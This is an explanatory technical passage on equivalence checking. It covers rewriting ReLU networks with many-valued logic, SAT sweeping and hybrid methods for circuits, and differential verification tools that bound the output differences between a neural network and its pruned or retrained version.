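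This example is rather artificial if x is always between 0 and 1, because the inner ReLU on the left then never switches off. But other identities need several layers even when the inputs are restricted to that range, such as ρ(x + ρ(y + z − 1) − 1) = ρ(ρ(x + y − 1) + z − 1). For x = 0.9, y = 0.8 and z = 0.6, both sides equal 0.3, although the inner neurons output 0.4 on the left and 0.7 on the right. Zhang and Bölcskei call such identities deep symmetries.

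### A logic for ReLU networks

Zhang and Bölcskei found a complete set of rules for these symmetries in Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Its operations extend the Boolean ones, and a ReLU network can compute each of them:

| Operation | Value | Written with ReLU | On bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ⊕ y | min(1, x + y) | 1 − ρ(1 − x − y) | OR |
| x ⊙ y | max(0, x + y − 1) | ρ(x + y − 1) | AND |
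| ¬x | 1 − x | 1 − x | NOT |

The deep symmetry above is the associative law, x ⊙ (y ⊙ z) = (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z. However, the Boolean distributive law, which proves the circuits a AND (b OR c) and (a AND b) OR (a AND c) equal, can fail for values between 0 and 1. At a = b = c = 0.5, a ⊙ (b ⊕ c) is 0.5, but (a ⊙ b) ⊕ (a ⊙ c) is 0.

The method has three steps: extraction, derivation and construction. Zhang and Bölcskei illustrate it with two networks whose layers have different widths:

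- N₁(x) = ρ(ρ(4x − 3) + ρ(2x − 1) − 1)
- N₂(x) = ρ(3ρ(2x − 1) − 2)

For x between 0 and 1, both compute max(0, 6x − 5).

**Extraction** turns each network into a formula. The program first replaces every ReLU with a version that also stops at 1, σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)). Here this changes nothing, because no neuron's input exceeds 1. A neuron whose input could reach 2 would become a pair, σ(t) + σ(t − 1). The program then reduces the weights one unit at a time with the rule:

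- σ(f) = (σ(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(f − x + 1)

For f = 2x − 1, σ(x − 1) is always 0 and σ(x) is x, so the neuron becomes x ⊙ x. In the same way, 4x − 3 becomes x ⊙ (x ⊙ (x ⊙ x)). The last neuron of N₁ combines its inputs u and v as u ⊙ v, and the last neuron of N₂ turns its input y into y ⊙ (y ⊙ y). Substituting the earlier formulas gives:

- N₁: (x ⊙ (x ⊙ (x ⊙ x))) ⊙ (x ⊙ x)
- N₂: (x ⊙ x) ⊙ ((x ⊙ x) ⊙ (x ⊙ x))

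**Derivation** rewrites one formula into the other. These two differ only in their brackets, so the associative law is enough. In general the program may need the other axioms of many-valued (MV) algebra, such as (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x, where both sides equal the larger of x and y. The logician C. C. Chang proved in the 1950s that these axioms are enough to derive either of two formulas from the other whenever they have the same values on all inputs.

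A single long formula no longer shows which part came from which neuron, so Zhang and Bölcskei keep each neuron's formula in its place in a layered graph. A step in a derivation can rewrite one formula, merge a layer into the next, or split off a new layer. Some intermediate graphs do not correspond to networks. For example, merging layers can produce a node for max(x₁, x₂), which no single neuron can compute.

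**Construction** turns the final graph back into a network. The program reads the weights from the formulas, restores the ReLUs with σ(t) = ρ(t) − ρ(t − 1), and merges duplicate neurons. If it applies this step directly to an extracted graph, it recovers the original network exactly.

The theorem covers networks with one output, whole-number weights and biases, inputs in the unit cube (each between 0 and 1), and outputs between 0 and 1. Two such networks compute the same function if and only if the MV axioms connect their formulas in finitely many steps. Both networks must also be non-degenerate:

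- every hidden neuron is on for some input and off for another
- no two neurons in the same layer compute the same function of their inputs
- every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero outgoing weight

The two-neuron network above fails the first condition because the weighted sum of its second hidden neuron, x₁ + 2x₂ + 1, is at least 1 on the whole unit square. We can fix this by lowering that neuron's bias from 1 to 0 and adjusting the output biases to compensate. In a deep network, finding neurons that are always on or always off can be a hard verification problem.

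Other kinds of weights need additional operations and axioms:

| Weights and biases | Added operation | Axiom system |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | none | MV algebra |
| Rational numbers | division by a whole number | divisible MV algebra |
| Real numbers | multiplication by a number from 0 to 1 | Riesz MV algebra |

With whole-number weights, the axioms produce no scaling symmetries. These symmetries appear once the logic allows division or multiplication by a constant. For real weights, the result also extends from the unit cube to any box of inputs, after rescaling. If the inputs can take only the values 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, more networks become equivalent and the logic needs extra axioms. For k = 1, these are the laws of Boolean algebra, and the method reduces to Shannon's.

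### Finding the steps

The theorem guarantees that a derivation exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. Zhang and Bölcskei give no bound on the number of steps, no running times and no experiments. They leave open whether an explicit procedure could avoid a blind search. For Boolean formulas, there is a set of rewriting rules that a program can apply in any order and always reach the same canonical form, but no comparable set is known for Łukasiewicz formulas.

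A program could list all derivations from the first formula until the second one appears. If the networks are equivalent, it will eventually succeed, but otherwise it will run forever. If the program also tested the networks on one rational input after another between derivations, it would always finish, because two different continuous functions must differ at some point with rational coordinates. However, it would probably take too long to be useful.

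Some equivalent pairs probably also require very long derivations. Checking equivalence is coNP-complete, so if every equivalent pair had a short derivation that a program could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers believe is false. The same obstacle exists for Boolean circuits, where rewriting is still useful because many practical changes need only a few local steps.

The length of the formulas can be a problem even before the search starts. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) proved that the formula for one neuron has at most 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables, where m is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. This bound is sometimes far too high. For 4x − 3 it is 15, but the formula above has only four occurrences. For a neuron with 784 weights of +1 or −1, however, the bound has 237 digits.

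Rational weights create another problem, because the extraction splits each neuron into as many copies as the common denominator of its weights and bias. If that denominator is 2²⁰, one neuron becomes about a million copies.

Practitioners are more likely to benefit from applying individual rules than from searching for a sequence of rules that turns one arbitrary network into another. Zhang and Bölcskei give the example of a network branch that computes (¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y). Reordering the terms puts x next to ¬x, and because x ⊙ ¬x = 0, the branch always outputs 0. Deleting it is therefore safe for every input in the unit square, and proving this doesn't require a solver. Compilers that rewrite computation graphs can also avoid the search, because the rules they applied are already known.

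### Networks that are only nearly equal

Retraining and rounding almost always change the function slightly. If N₂'s inner weight changes from 2 to 1.99, its output at x = 1 falls from 1 to 0.97. No sequence of axioms can connect the two versions, because every axiom preserves the output exactly. For the same reason, the axioms can't connect two classifiers that are only top-1 equivalent, meaning that they choose the same class but with different scores.

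We could add a rule that permits a small change, such as replacing a neuron with one whose output differs by at most 0.001. But small differences add up, so the program would have to calculate error bounds as well as rewrite formulas.

ε-equivalence cannot have a canonical form either, because having the same form is a transitive relation and ε-equivalence is not. Top-1 equivalence is transitive, so it can have a canonical form, which the class-by-class decision diagrams provide for binarized networks.

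## Finding and merging matching internal points

Practical circuit checkers rely more on sweeping than on rewriting one circuit into the other, which works only if a program can find the right steps. In sweeping, the checker looks for internal equivalences (pairs of points inside the two designs that carry the same value on every input), proves them one at a time, and merges each proved pair. After each merge the two designs share more gates and less remains to compare, which is the main reason equivalence checking works on large circuits.

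### A small example

Take the earlier pair of circuits, (a AND b) OR (a AND c) and a AND (b OR c), and let each combine its result with a fourth input, d:

- Original: q = a AND b, r = a AND c, g = q OR r, y = g AND d
- Replacement: p = b OR c, f = a AND p, y′ = f AND d

The checker runs both circuits on a few random inputs and records the bit at every point for each input. The bits recorded at a point form its signature. Two points with different signatures can't be equal, so the checker only has to consider points whose signatures match. The table uses the random inputs abcd = 1101, 0110, 1001 and 0011. The last column adds a fifth input, 1010, which the checker finds later.

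| Point | Signature on four inputs | Signature on five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| q | 1000 | 10000 |
| r | 0000 | 00001 |
| g | 1000 | 10001 |
| p | 1101 | 11011 |
| f | 1000 | 10001 |
| y | 1000 | 10000 |
| y′ | 1000 | 10000 |

After four inputs, q, g, f, y and y′ all look the same, and r looks as if it were always 0. The checker starts near the inputs and uses the SAT solver to check whether r can ever be 1. The solver returns SAT with the input 1010. The checker then simulates this counterexample at every point, which splits the group of five into one group with g and f and another with q, y and y′.

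The next candidates are g and f. The solver returns UNSAT, so they are equal and the checker merges them by connecting y′ to g instead of f. Now y and y′ are both the AND of g and d, and the table of existing nodes identifies them as the same node. This proves the circuits equivalent after two solver calls, neither of which involved d.

Working from the inputs towards the outputs keeps each proof short. By the time the checker reaches a pair deep in the circuit, it has usually merged many of the points that feed the pair, so the proof only has to cover the few gates between those points and the pair.

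Simulation takes little computation compared with proof. Chen and colleagues simulated about a million random inputs on an industrial miter with 12,499 gates in less than 0.1 seconds, which left 113 candidate pairs. They add that most candidates found this way really are equal.

### Hashing and cut points

Structural hashing, which uses a table of existing nodes, takes almost no computation but only finds nodes with identical inputs. Kuehlmann and colleagues extended it to look one level further back, at the four signals that feed a node's two inputs. Their program sorts each arrangement of these signals into one of 235 cases and replaces it with a standard version. For example, it stores XOR and XNOR as one node, with an inverter on the connection for one of them. After every merge, the program rechecks the gates downstream, because one merge often makes others possible.

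The program uses binary decision diagrams instead of a SAT solver to prove the remaining pairs equivalent. It handles the smallest diagrams first and sets aside any that exceed a size limit. If sweeping doesn't settle the question, the program runs a SAT search for a while and then returns to sweeping with a higher size limit.

Diagrams that start from the circuit's inputs eventually become too large, so the program also starts new ones at cut points. A cut point is an internal point that the program treats as a free input, ignoring the gates that produce its value. A proof that uses cut points is still valid because it covers every combination of values at those points, including combinations that never occur.

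Those extra combinations can cause false differences. Suppose one design computes g OR a where the other uses a. The two are equal, because g is 1 only when a is 1. But if the checker cuts at g, it can set g = 1 and a = 0 and report a difference that no real input produces. Kuehlmann and colleagues resolve such cases by putting the functions of the cut points back into the diagram, one at a time, until either the difference disappears or the diagram depends only on real inputs, in which case the difference is real.

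### Why arithmetic is still hard

Sweeping needs a short proof for every pair, but pairs in arithmetic circuits often have none. Each sum bit of an adder is the XOR of two input bits and a carry, so adding many numbers creates long chains of XOR gates. An AND gate outputs 0 as soon as one input is 0, but the solver can't determine the output of an XOR chain until it has set every input bit. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* notes that the clause learning in most modern SAT solvers can require exponentially large proofs for XOR constraints. Gauss-Jordan elimination, the standard way to solve systems of linear equations, handles XOR constraints in polynomial time, but it can't handle other constraints, such as the AND gates that compute carries.

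Chen and colleagues compared a SAT solver with their specialized simulation on candidate pairs from the 12,499-gate miter. The simulation in effect tries every input to the small part of the circuit that feeds each pair.

| Inputs that feed the pair | SAT solver | Exhaustive simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.75 s | under 0.01 s |
| 20 | 5.5 s | under 0.01 s |
| 22 | 29 s | 0.02 s |
| 24 | 137 s | 0.08 s |
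| 26 | 904 s | 0.65 s |
| 28 | over 1 hour | 2.9 s |
| 30 | over 1 hour | 13 s |

In the same miter, the SAT solver proved other pairs with up to 96 inputs in under 0.01 seconds, while simulation failed on them. The HybridCEC tool therefore combines the two methods. It estimates the density of XOR chains around each pair and uses simulation when the density is high. It simulates in blocks to save memory, but simulating a pair with 40 inputs still takes about half a day.

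If HybridCEC has proved that two adders match, and another pair of adders has exactly the same gates as the first pair, it merges the second pair without a new proof. This removed 56% of all candidate pairs.

The HybridCEC tests used 50 industrial miters built from adders and multipliers, each joining two equivalent circuits. The table shows how many each method proved within an hour per miter. ABC is a widely used open-source program for synthesis and checking.

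| Method | Miters proved |
|---|---|
| HybridCEC | 45 |
| HybridCEC without skipping repeated structures | 39 |
| HybridCEC with only the SAT solver | 27 |
| HybridCEC with only simulation | 18 |
| ABC's sweeping command | 25 |
| SAT solver on the whole miter | 26 |
| Decision diagrams on the whole miter | 23 |

On these circuits, sweeping with a SAT solver was hardly better than giving the solver the whole miter. Sweeping helped only once the checker could also prove the XOR-heavy pairs. A parallel version on 64 processor cores proved 47 miters, each in at most 76 seconds. No method proved the remaining three, which have 14,000 to 25,000 gates.

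### Similar structure matters more than size

A multiplier forms partial products, adds them up until only two rows remain, and then adds those two rows in a final adder. There are many designs for the last two steps. *ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared one optimized 64-bit multiplier with unoptimized multipliers of various designs. All of them compute the same products.

| Design of the other multiplier | Time to prove equivalence |
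|---|---|
| Same design | 3 s |
| Different final adder | 3 s to 5,083 s, depending on the adder |
| Different second stage | no result within the time limit |

Checking a 64-bit multiplier against its optimized version took 3 seconds, even though SAT solvers could not finish comparing the two much smaller 16-bit multipliers in the earlier example in 12 hours. The check was fast because the optimizer had left most of the internal sums intact. If the second stage adds the partial products in a different order, few internal sums match and sweeping has little to merge.

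ReVEAL uses this to verify optimized multipliers. It starts with a library of unoptimized multipliers, each proved correct by algebra, which works well while the original structure is still visible. Given an optimized multiplier, ReVEAL predicts its design with a neural network, picks the matching multiplier from the library and runs an ordinary equivalence check on the two. A wrong prediction can waste time but can't produce a false proof. In tests on 64 designs of 64-bit multipliers, ABC's sweeping command proved every one equivalent to its match, in 7 to 9 seconds on average. A SAT solver without ABC's sweeping also proved them all, but averaged 97 seconds on multipliers from one optimizer and 187 seconds on those from another.

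The same difficulty arises when a program translates a quantized network into gates. If a compiler changes the order in which a neuron's products are added, the checker has to prove that two large adders always give the same output. The neuron's output is a natural place to merge, but proving that pair equivalent may be very hard.

This difficulty mostly disappears over the real numbers, where the order of additions doesn't affect the sum. A neuron's weighted sum is a linear expression, and a program can compare two such expressions by collecting terms. The obstacle in real-valued networks is usually a lack of equal pairs, rather than the difficulty of proving them equal.

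### Which neurons stay equal

Two versions of a circuit usually have many equal internal points because synthesis makes local changes that each preserve the circuit's function. A change to one part of an adder leaves the values everywhere else the same. Most changes to neural networks alter far more of the internal values.

| Changed network | Neurons that remain exactly equal |
|---|---|
| Some neurons removed, no retraining | all that remain, up to and including the first layer with a removal; later ones only if the removal doesn't affect them |
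| Some weights removed, no retraining | those that kept all their weights and receive only unchanged values |
| Pruned and retrained | usually none, except in layers that retraining left fixed |
| Distilled into a smaller network | usually none |
| Trained again from scratch | usually none |

The pruning method therefore strongly affects how many internal points still match. If a program removes a random 20% of the weights, a neuron with ten inputs has about an 11% chance of keeping all its weights, and one with 784 inputs has almost no chance. But removing ten whole neurons from the fifth layer leaves the first four layers identical.

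Engineers usually adjust the remaining parameters after pruning to recover accuracy (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026, *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*). This retraining typically changes every weight a little. Distillation goes further by training the small network from scratch, and it doesn't require any neuron in the small network to match one in the large network.

Merging is very useful for networks that keep exact matches, as some do. An engineer who adapts a network to a new task often retrains only the last few layers. A checker can then merge all the earlier layers without calling a solver. This roughly halves the number of unstable neurons in those layers of the product network. It also removes the false differences that arise when a verifier bounds the two identical copies separately, because each merged neuron has one value.

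### Matching neurons by their behavior

If the two networks list their neurons in a different order or scale them differently, the checker first has to find out which neurons might correspond. Sample inputs can help here, as they do for circuits. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, proposes a method for ReLU networks with the same architecture:

1. Rescale each neuron's parameters to a standard length and adjust the next layer to compensate.
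2. Run both networks on the same sample inputs and record whether each neuron is on or off.
3. For each pair of neurons, calculate the distance between their on-off patterns.
4. Pair up the neurons of each layer so that the total distance is as small as possible.

The distance depends on how much the patterns overlap. If one neuron is on for samples 1, 2, 3 and 5 and another is on for samples 2, 3, 5 and 6, both are on for three of the five samples where at least one is on. Their similarity is 3/5, so their distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For long patterns, the method compares short random summaries (MinHash sketches) that approximately preserve this distance.

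Kutomanov wants to measure how similar two networks are, so a close match is a useful result, but for sweeping it would only be a candidate for merging. An on-off pattern also contains less information about a neuron than a signature does about a gate. If h₁ and h₂ are outputs of ReLU neurons, they are never negative, so ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂) are on for the same inputs. Yet their values differ whenever h₂ is positive, and no rescaling makes them equal. A checker that needs exact matches should therefore compare the neurons' values, allowing for small rounding errors.

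Comparing values would also expose the main problem with retrained networks, which is that two neurons whose weights differ slightly will usually give different values on the first sample that activates them. Two gates that differ on one input in a million, by contrast, will probably have the same signature at first. With neurons, the checker would quickly split every group until no candidates remained, leaving it with the original product network.

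Two networks' first layers can carry the same information even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other, even after rescaling. For example, if the inputs x₁ and x₂ are never negative, one first layer might pass on x₁ and x₂ while the other computes s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ + 2x₂. The second network can recover x₁ as 2s − t and x₂ as t − s, so its next layer can compute everything the first network's next layer can. Sweeping could still find matches in the second layer, but only by reasoning about the first and second layers together.

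### Proving that neurons are equal

Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, gives a way to prove neurons equal and merge them using only their parameters. A bisimulation is a way of grouping the parts of a system so that all the parts in a group behave alike at every step. In Prabhakar's version, two neurons of a layer may share a group if they meet three conditions:

- they have the same activation function
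- they have the same bias
- for every group in the previous layer, the weights they receive from that group have the same total

The third condition allows individual weights to differ. In one of the paper's examples, two neurons receive values from the same pair of neurons in the previous layer. One has weights 1 and 3, and the other has weights 2 and 2. If the two earlier neurons always have equal values, v, each later neuron receives 4v from them. The program can merge the earlier pair into one neuron, then merge the later pair, and connect the two merged neurons with a weight of 4.

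The algorithm starts with all the neurons of a layer in one group and splits groups that violate a condition until none do. Sweeping splits groups in a similar way, but this algorithm compares weights instead of simulated values and needs no solver. It always finds the smallest network that this kind of merging can produce. The running time is at most proportional to n̂ × (m + n log n), where n is the number of neurons, m is the number of connections and n̂ is the number of neurons left after merging.

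Prabhakar uses the method to shrink a single network, but it could also compare two. A program would join them at a shared input and run the algorithm on the result. If each output of one network ended up in the same group as the matching output of the other, the two would be strictly equivalent. If not, they might still be equivalent, because neurons with different weights can also always produce equal values.

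In this respect, the method is closer to structural hashing than to sweeping. It misses neurons that differ only in scale, unless the program rescales them first. It also misses neurons that are equal only within the input region, such as a ReLU neuron that is always active in that region and a copy without the ReLU.

Cut points don't solve this problem. Suppose two neurons in the first layer compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and two neurons in the next layer compute:

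- A = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
- B = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

A and B are equal for every x. If x is positive, h₂ is 0 and A and B both equal x. Otherwise, h₁ is 0 and A and B are both 0. But if the checker cuts after the first layer, it can set h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, which gives A = 2 and B = 1. This is a false difference, because h₁ and h₂ are never both positive.

In general, if the checker lets every value in the previous layer vary freely within a range, two ReLU neurons that are sometimes on can be equal only if their weights and biases are the same, so comparing their parameters is enough and no solver is needed. To find equalities like the one between A and B, the checker has to include earlier layers in the query, which also puts those layers' unstable neurons back into it.

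Prabhakar reports no experiments and says that in many networks exact merging may not group many neurons. Kutomanov finds likely matches but does not prove them equal. Neither method combines simulation, proof and merging, and there may be no published tool that does so for two real-valued networks.

### Merging neurons that are only similar

Since exact matches are scarce, Prabhakar also defines a version with a tolerance δ. Neurons may share a group if their biases, and their total weights from each earlier group, differ by at most δ. This allows more merging, but the result is no longer unique. Suppose δ = 0.2 and two neurons have incoming weights of 0.8 and 1.0. The merged neuron can take either weight. A third neuron may be close enough to merge with the second but too far from the first, so the result also depends on which pair the program merges.

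Every such merge also introduces an error. In Prabhakar's bound, a ReLU layer can multiply the error it receives by the number of neurons in the previous layer times the largest weight. With 100 neurons and a largest weight of 0.5, the error can grow by a factor of 50 in a single layer.

The verifier CORA handles the error differently, as Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. It removes neurons whose values have similar bounds and adds an interval to the next layer's biases that covers everything those neurons could have contributed. The smaller network produces a set of possible outputs that always contains the original output. If no output in the set violates the property, the property holds for the original network. If the check fails because the intervals are too wide, CORA restores some of the detail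 and tries again.

This has a serious weakness for comparing two networks. If a neuron in the reference network and its exact copy in the changed network both have values between 0.4 and 0.5, their contributions to the output difference, with weights 1 and −1, cancel completely. But CORA's interval for their combined contribution is −0.1 to 0.1, because it no longer records that the values were equal. Similar bounds are enough to make a network smaller, but checking equivalence requires knowing that two neurons have similar values on the same input.

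Elboher and colleagues want a separate program to be able to check such merging. One part of each proof shows that the smaller network satisfies the property, and the other shows that its outputs cover those of the original. Sweeping on networks could divide proofs the same way, with a separate proof for each merge. Their paper describes work in progress and contains no measurements.

Plate and colleagues merge similar neurons, without any proof, to speed up optimization problems that contain a trained network, such as the design of a chemical plant. They run the network on sample inputs, merge neurons whose on-off patterns are highly correlated, and adjust the remaining parameters to compensate. They also remove neurons that are almost always off, and drop the ReLU from those that are almost always on. On the plant problem, this cut computing time by 40% to 50%, and the solutions stayed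 within 1% of the original. This suggests that trained networks contain neurons similar enough to merge, but good average accuracy on samples does not bound the error for every input.

A distilled network has no neurons that can be paired with the original network's, but a checker can still compare the two networks' outputs. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, call this "bisimulation", although their definition places no condition on the hidden neurons. They join the two networks into a product network and compute a bound ε on the difference between their outputs. They then prove a safety property of the small network with an extra margin of ε, so the property also holds for the large one.

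They tried this on 27 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, replacing six hidden layers of 50 neurons with two layers of 10. The bound ε ranged from 0.0013 to 0.18. The small networks were enough to prove the property for 18 of the originals, usually in under a second each. For the other nine, ε was too large to determine whether the property held, although six of them were safe.

The method saves at most about 20% of the total time, though Xiang and Shao describe the saving as significant, because the nine networks it left undecided were mostly the slow ones. Checking all 27 original networks directly took about 2,240 seconds, and these nine, which still need a direct check, accounted for about 1,790 of them. Computing ε also requires an analysis of the large network, so the approach makes more sense if an engineer plans to check many properties.

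For retrained and quantized networks, a checker can still use the similarity between matched neurons without merging them, by adding a variable for the difference between each pair's values. A bound on that difference, such as at most 0.01, is weaker than an equality but often holds when the values are not exactly equal.

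## Bounding the difference between two networks layer by layer

Differential verification computes a range that contains the difference between two neurons' values for every input in the region, whereas sweeping proves the neurons equal. Differential verification uses the ranges for one layer to help compute those for the next, much as each merge in a circuit shortens later proofs. If the ranges at the outputs lie within ±ε, the two networks are ε-equivalent on that region.

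A pruned or retrained network usually has the same layers as its reference network, so the checker can pair each neuron with the one in the same position and doesn't need simulation to match them.

The method probably comes more from program verification than from circuit verification. Teuber and colleagues liken product networks to product programs, which combine two programs into one so that a tool for single programs can compare them. Their way of storing and propagating bounds also comes from software analysis. The method may resemble sweeping only because in both fields the two designs are similar inside but too large to compare only at the outputs.

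### From one neuron to three layers

Suppose the reference network contains the neuron ReLU(x), the changed network contains ReLU(0.9x), and x lies between −1 and 1. A verifier that bounds the neurons separately finds that the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.9. It must then allow for any difference from 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 to 1 − 0 = 1, although the two networks would need different values of x to reach either extreme.

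Tracking the difference gives a much narrower range. Before the ReLU, the difference is x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU can shrink the difference between two values, but it can't enlarge it or reverse its sign, so the computed range after the ReLU is still −0.1 to 0.1, although the true difference lies between 0 and 0.1.

For the next layer, let h and h′ be the values that arrive from the reference network and the changed network, and let d = h − h′. If the next layer has weights W and biases b in the reference network, and W′ and b′ in the changed one, its weighted sums differ by:

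- W·d + (W − W′)·h′ + (b − b′)

The first term carries forward the difference from the previous layer. The second adds the effect of the changed weights, which grows with the activations h′. The formula is exact, but errors arise because the checker has only ranges for d and h′.

The table continues the example with two more layers of one neuron each. Both neurons have a weight of 2 in the reference network and 1.9 in the changed one, and there are no biases.

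| Layer | Old difference × weight | Weight change × activation | Tracked range | True range | Range from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.9 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.09 | −0.2 to 0.29 | 0 to 0.29 | −1.71 to 2 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 0.58 | 0 to 0.171 | −0.4 to 0.751 | 0 to 0.751 | −3.249 to 4 |

The upper end grows because the outputs actually move apart. Each layer doubles the old difference and adds a new one, so the outputs differ by 0.751 at x = 1. The lower end is purely an error of the method, since the reference output is never smaller than the other network's. It comes from doubling the first layer's −0.1 twice.

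Wide layers make this much worse. If a neuron has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, differences of up to 0.01 in the previous layer can add up to a difference of 0.1. After two such layers the bound is 1, and after three it is 10, even if both networks have the same weights in these layers. In a real network many of these differences would cancel, but separate ranges don't show which differences rise and fall together.

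### Storing formulas instead of ranges

Brandon Paulsen, Jingbo Wang and Chao Wang brought differential verification to neural networks in 2020 with a tool called ReluDiff. The same group's NeuroDiff followed that year and outperformed it. For each neuron, both tools bound the difference between its values in the two networks, using a symbolic interval whose lower and upper bounds are linear functions of the inputs. If two neurons each have a difference of 0.1x, with x between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the formulas cancel to 0, while numeric ranges would give −0.2 to 0.2. Neither tool could check whether two classifiers choose the same class.

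VeryDiff uses zonotopes instead. A zonotope is a star set whose variables have no constraint except that each lies between −1 and 1. It describes every value in a layer by a formula of this kind:

- c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + gₙεₙ

The range of the value is c plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the g's. Some of the ε's stand for inputs and the rest for approximation errors. Because all the formulas share the same ε's, the formulas show which values vary together. A program can compute weighted sums of zonotopes exactly as matrix products.

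A zonotope can't follow the bend in an unstable ReLU, so the tool encloses the ReLU in a slanted band and adds a new ε for the band's width. In the one-neuron example, x is just ε₁, and the two outputs become:

- reference neuron: 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂
- changed neuron: 0.225 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.225ε₃

Subtracting these gives a range of −0.5 to 0.55, which is narrower than −0.9 to 1. The error terms ε₂ and ε₃ still don't cancel, because the analysis treats them as unrelated. VeryDiff therefore propagates a third zonotope for the difference. It starts at 0, since both networks receive the same input, and becomes 0.1ε₁ after the first weights. After the ReLU it is 0.05ε₁ + 0.05ε₄, which again lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

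The rule for a ReLU depends on whether each of the two neurons is always off, always on or unstable within the region, which gives nine cases. The table shows the new difference in each.

| | Changed neuron off | Changed neuron on | Changed neuron unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference neuron off | 0 | minus the changed neuron's value | minus the changed neuron's approximate output |
| Reference neuron on | the reference neuron's value | the old difference | the old difference, a correction and a new error term |
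| Reference neuron unstable | the reference neuron's approximate output | the old difference, a correction and a new error term | a scaled-down old difference and a new error term |

Only three of the nine cases add a new error term to the difference. If the reference neuron is unstable with weighted sum u and the changed neuron is always on with weighted sum v, then ReLU(u) − v = (u − v) + ReLU(−u). The tool already has a formula for u − v, so it only has to approximate the correction, ReLU(−u).

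If the final ranges are too wide, VeryDiff halves the input region and checks each half separately. When the one-neuron example is cut at x = 0, both neurons are off in one half and on in the other, so the range shrinks to the true 0 to 0.1. With several inputs, VeryDiff estimates each input's direct effect on the outputs and its indirect effect through unstable neurons, then halves the range of the input with the largest total. VeryDiff is sound but not complete, because repeated halving isn't guaranteed to settle every question.

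### What the difference bounds add

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other tools on ε-equivalence. They used 306 queries on ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with 5 to 30 percent of their neurons removed, with ε = 0.05, and 701 queries on a digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons and 5 percent of its neurons removed, with ε = 1. Each tool had two minutes and one processor thread per query.

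| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: differences found | Digits (MNIST): proved | Digits (MNIST): differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

VeryDiff proved the most in both sets, but α,β-CROWN found more differences between the digit networks. The researchers suspect this is because α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample with methods from adversarial attacks. An engineer could run such a search first, then use VeryDiff on the queries for which it finds no counterexample.

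The comparison is somewhat unfair to α,β-CROWN, which normally runs on a GPU. On the digit networks, it also spent 80% of its time tightening the bounds of individual neurons, so Teuber and colleagues warn that the speedups on those networks may be exaggerated.

NeuroDiff needed a separate comparison because its program checks only one chosen output. On this easier, single-output property, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu queries and NeuroDiff proved 121. For digit queries, VeryDiff proved 457 and NeuroDiff proved 410.

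The evaluation also included VeryDiff with the difference zonotope switched off. That version propagates a zonotope through each network, using the same input variables for both, and subtracts the results at the end. Comparing it with full VeryDiff shows how much difference tracking contributes.

| Networks and property | Proved with tracking | Proved without |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, pruned, ε-equivalence | 150 | 149 |
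| Digits, pruned, ε-equivalence | 352 | 23 |
| Digits, pruned and retrained, ε-equivalence | 484 | 106 |
| Digits, pruned, Top-1 | 885 | 895 |
| Digits, pruned and retrained, Top-1 | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| Particle jets, pruned and retrained, δ-Top-1 | 77 | 73 |
| Rice, pruned, δ-Top-1 | 236 | 200 |
| Rice, pruned and retrained, δ-Top-1 | 347 | 339 |

Tracking the difference between the two networks had almost no effect on the number of proofs on ACAS Xu. These networks have only five inputs, so a few rounds of halving cut the input region into pieces small enough that bounding each network separately is sufficient. VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu must come mostly from other parts of the tool.

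A digit image has 784 inputs, so halving the range of one pixel barely shrinks the region. Tracking therefore matters far more, and the version without it proved nothing on the larger balls. This is encouraging for larger networks, which usually have many inputs, but the result applies only to ε-equivalence.

### Why plain Top-1 checks gain nothing

Tracking slightly reduced the number of proofs of Top-1 equivalence. Suppose a network has two classes, and call the first score minus the second its lead. The reference network chooses class 1 whenever its lead is at least 0. If the difference bounds show that the two networks' leads never differ by more than 0.2, then when the reference network chooses class 1, the changed network's lead is at least −0.2, so it could still choose class 2.

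Tighter bounds don't help, because even if the leads differ by at most 0.001, the changed network's lead could be −0.001. The difference bound settles the question only if it rules out any fall in the lead, which is unlikely after pruning. Teuber and colleagues argue that every form of differential verification has this weakness, however it stores its bounds. Computing the extra zonotope also takes time that could be spent halving the region.

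A confidence margin solves the problem. For δ-Top-1 equivalence with δ = 0.9, the check covers only inputs on which the reference network's lead is at least about 2.2. If the two networks' leads differ by at most 0.2, the changed network's lead is at least about 2.0, so it predicts the same class. With more classes, VeryDiff takes each ordered pair and uses a linear solver to search for a point where the reference network predicts the first class with the required margin but the changed network gives the second a higher score.

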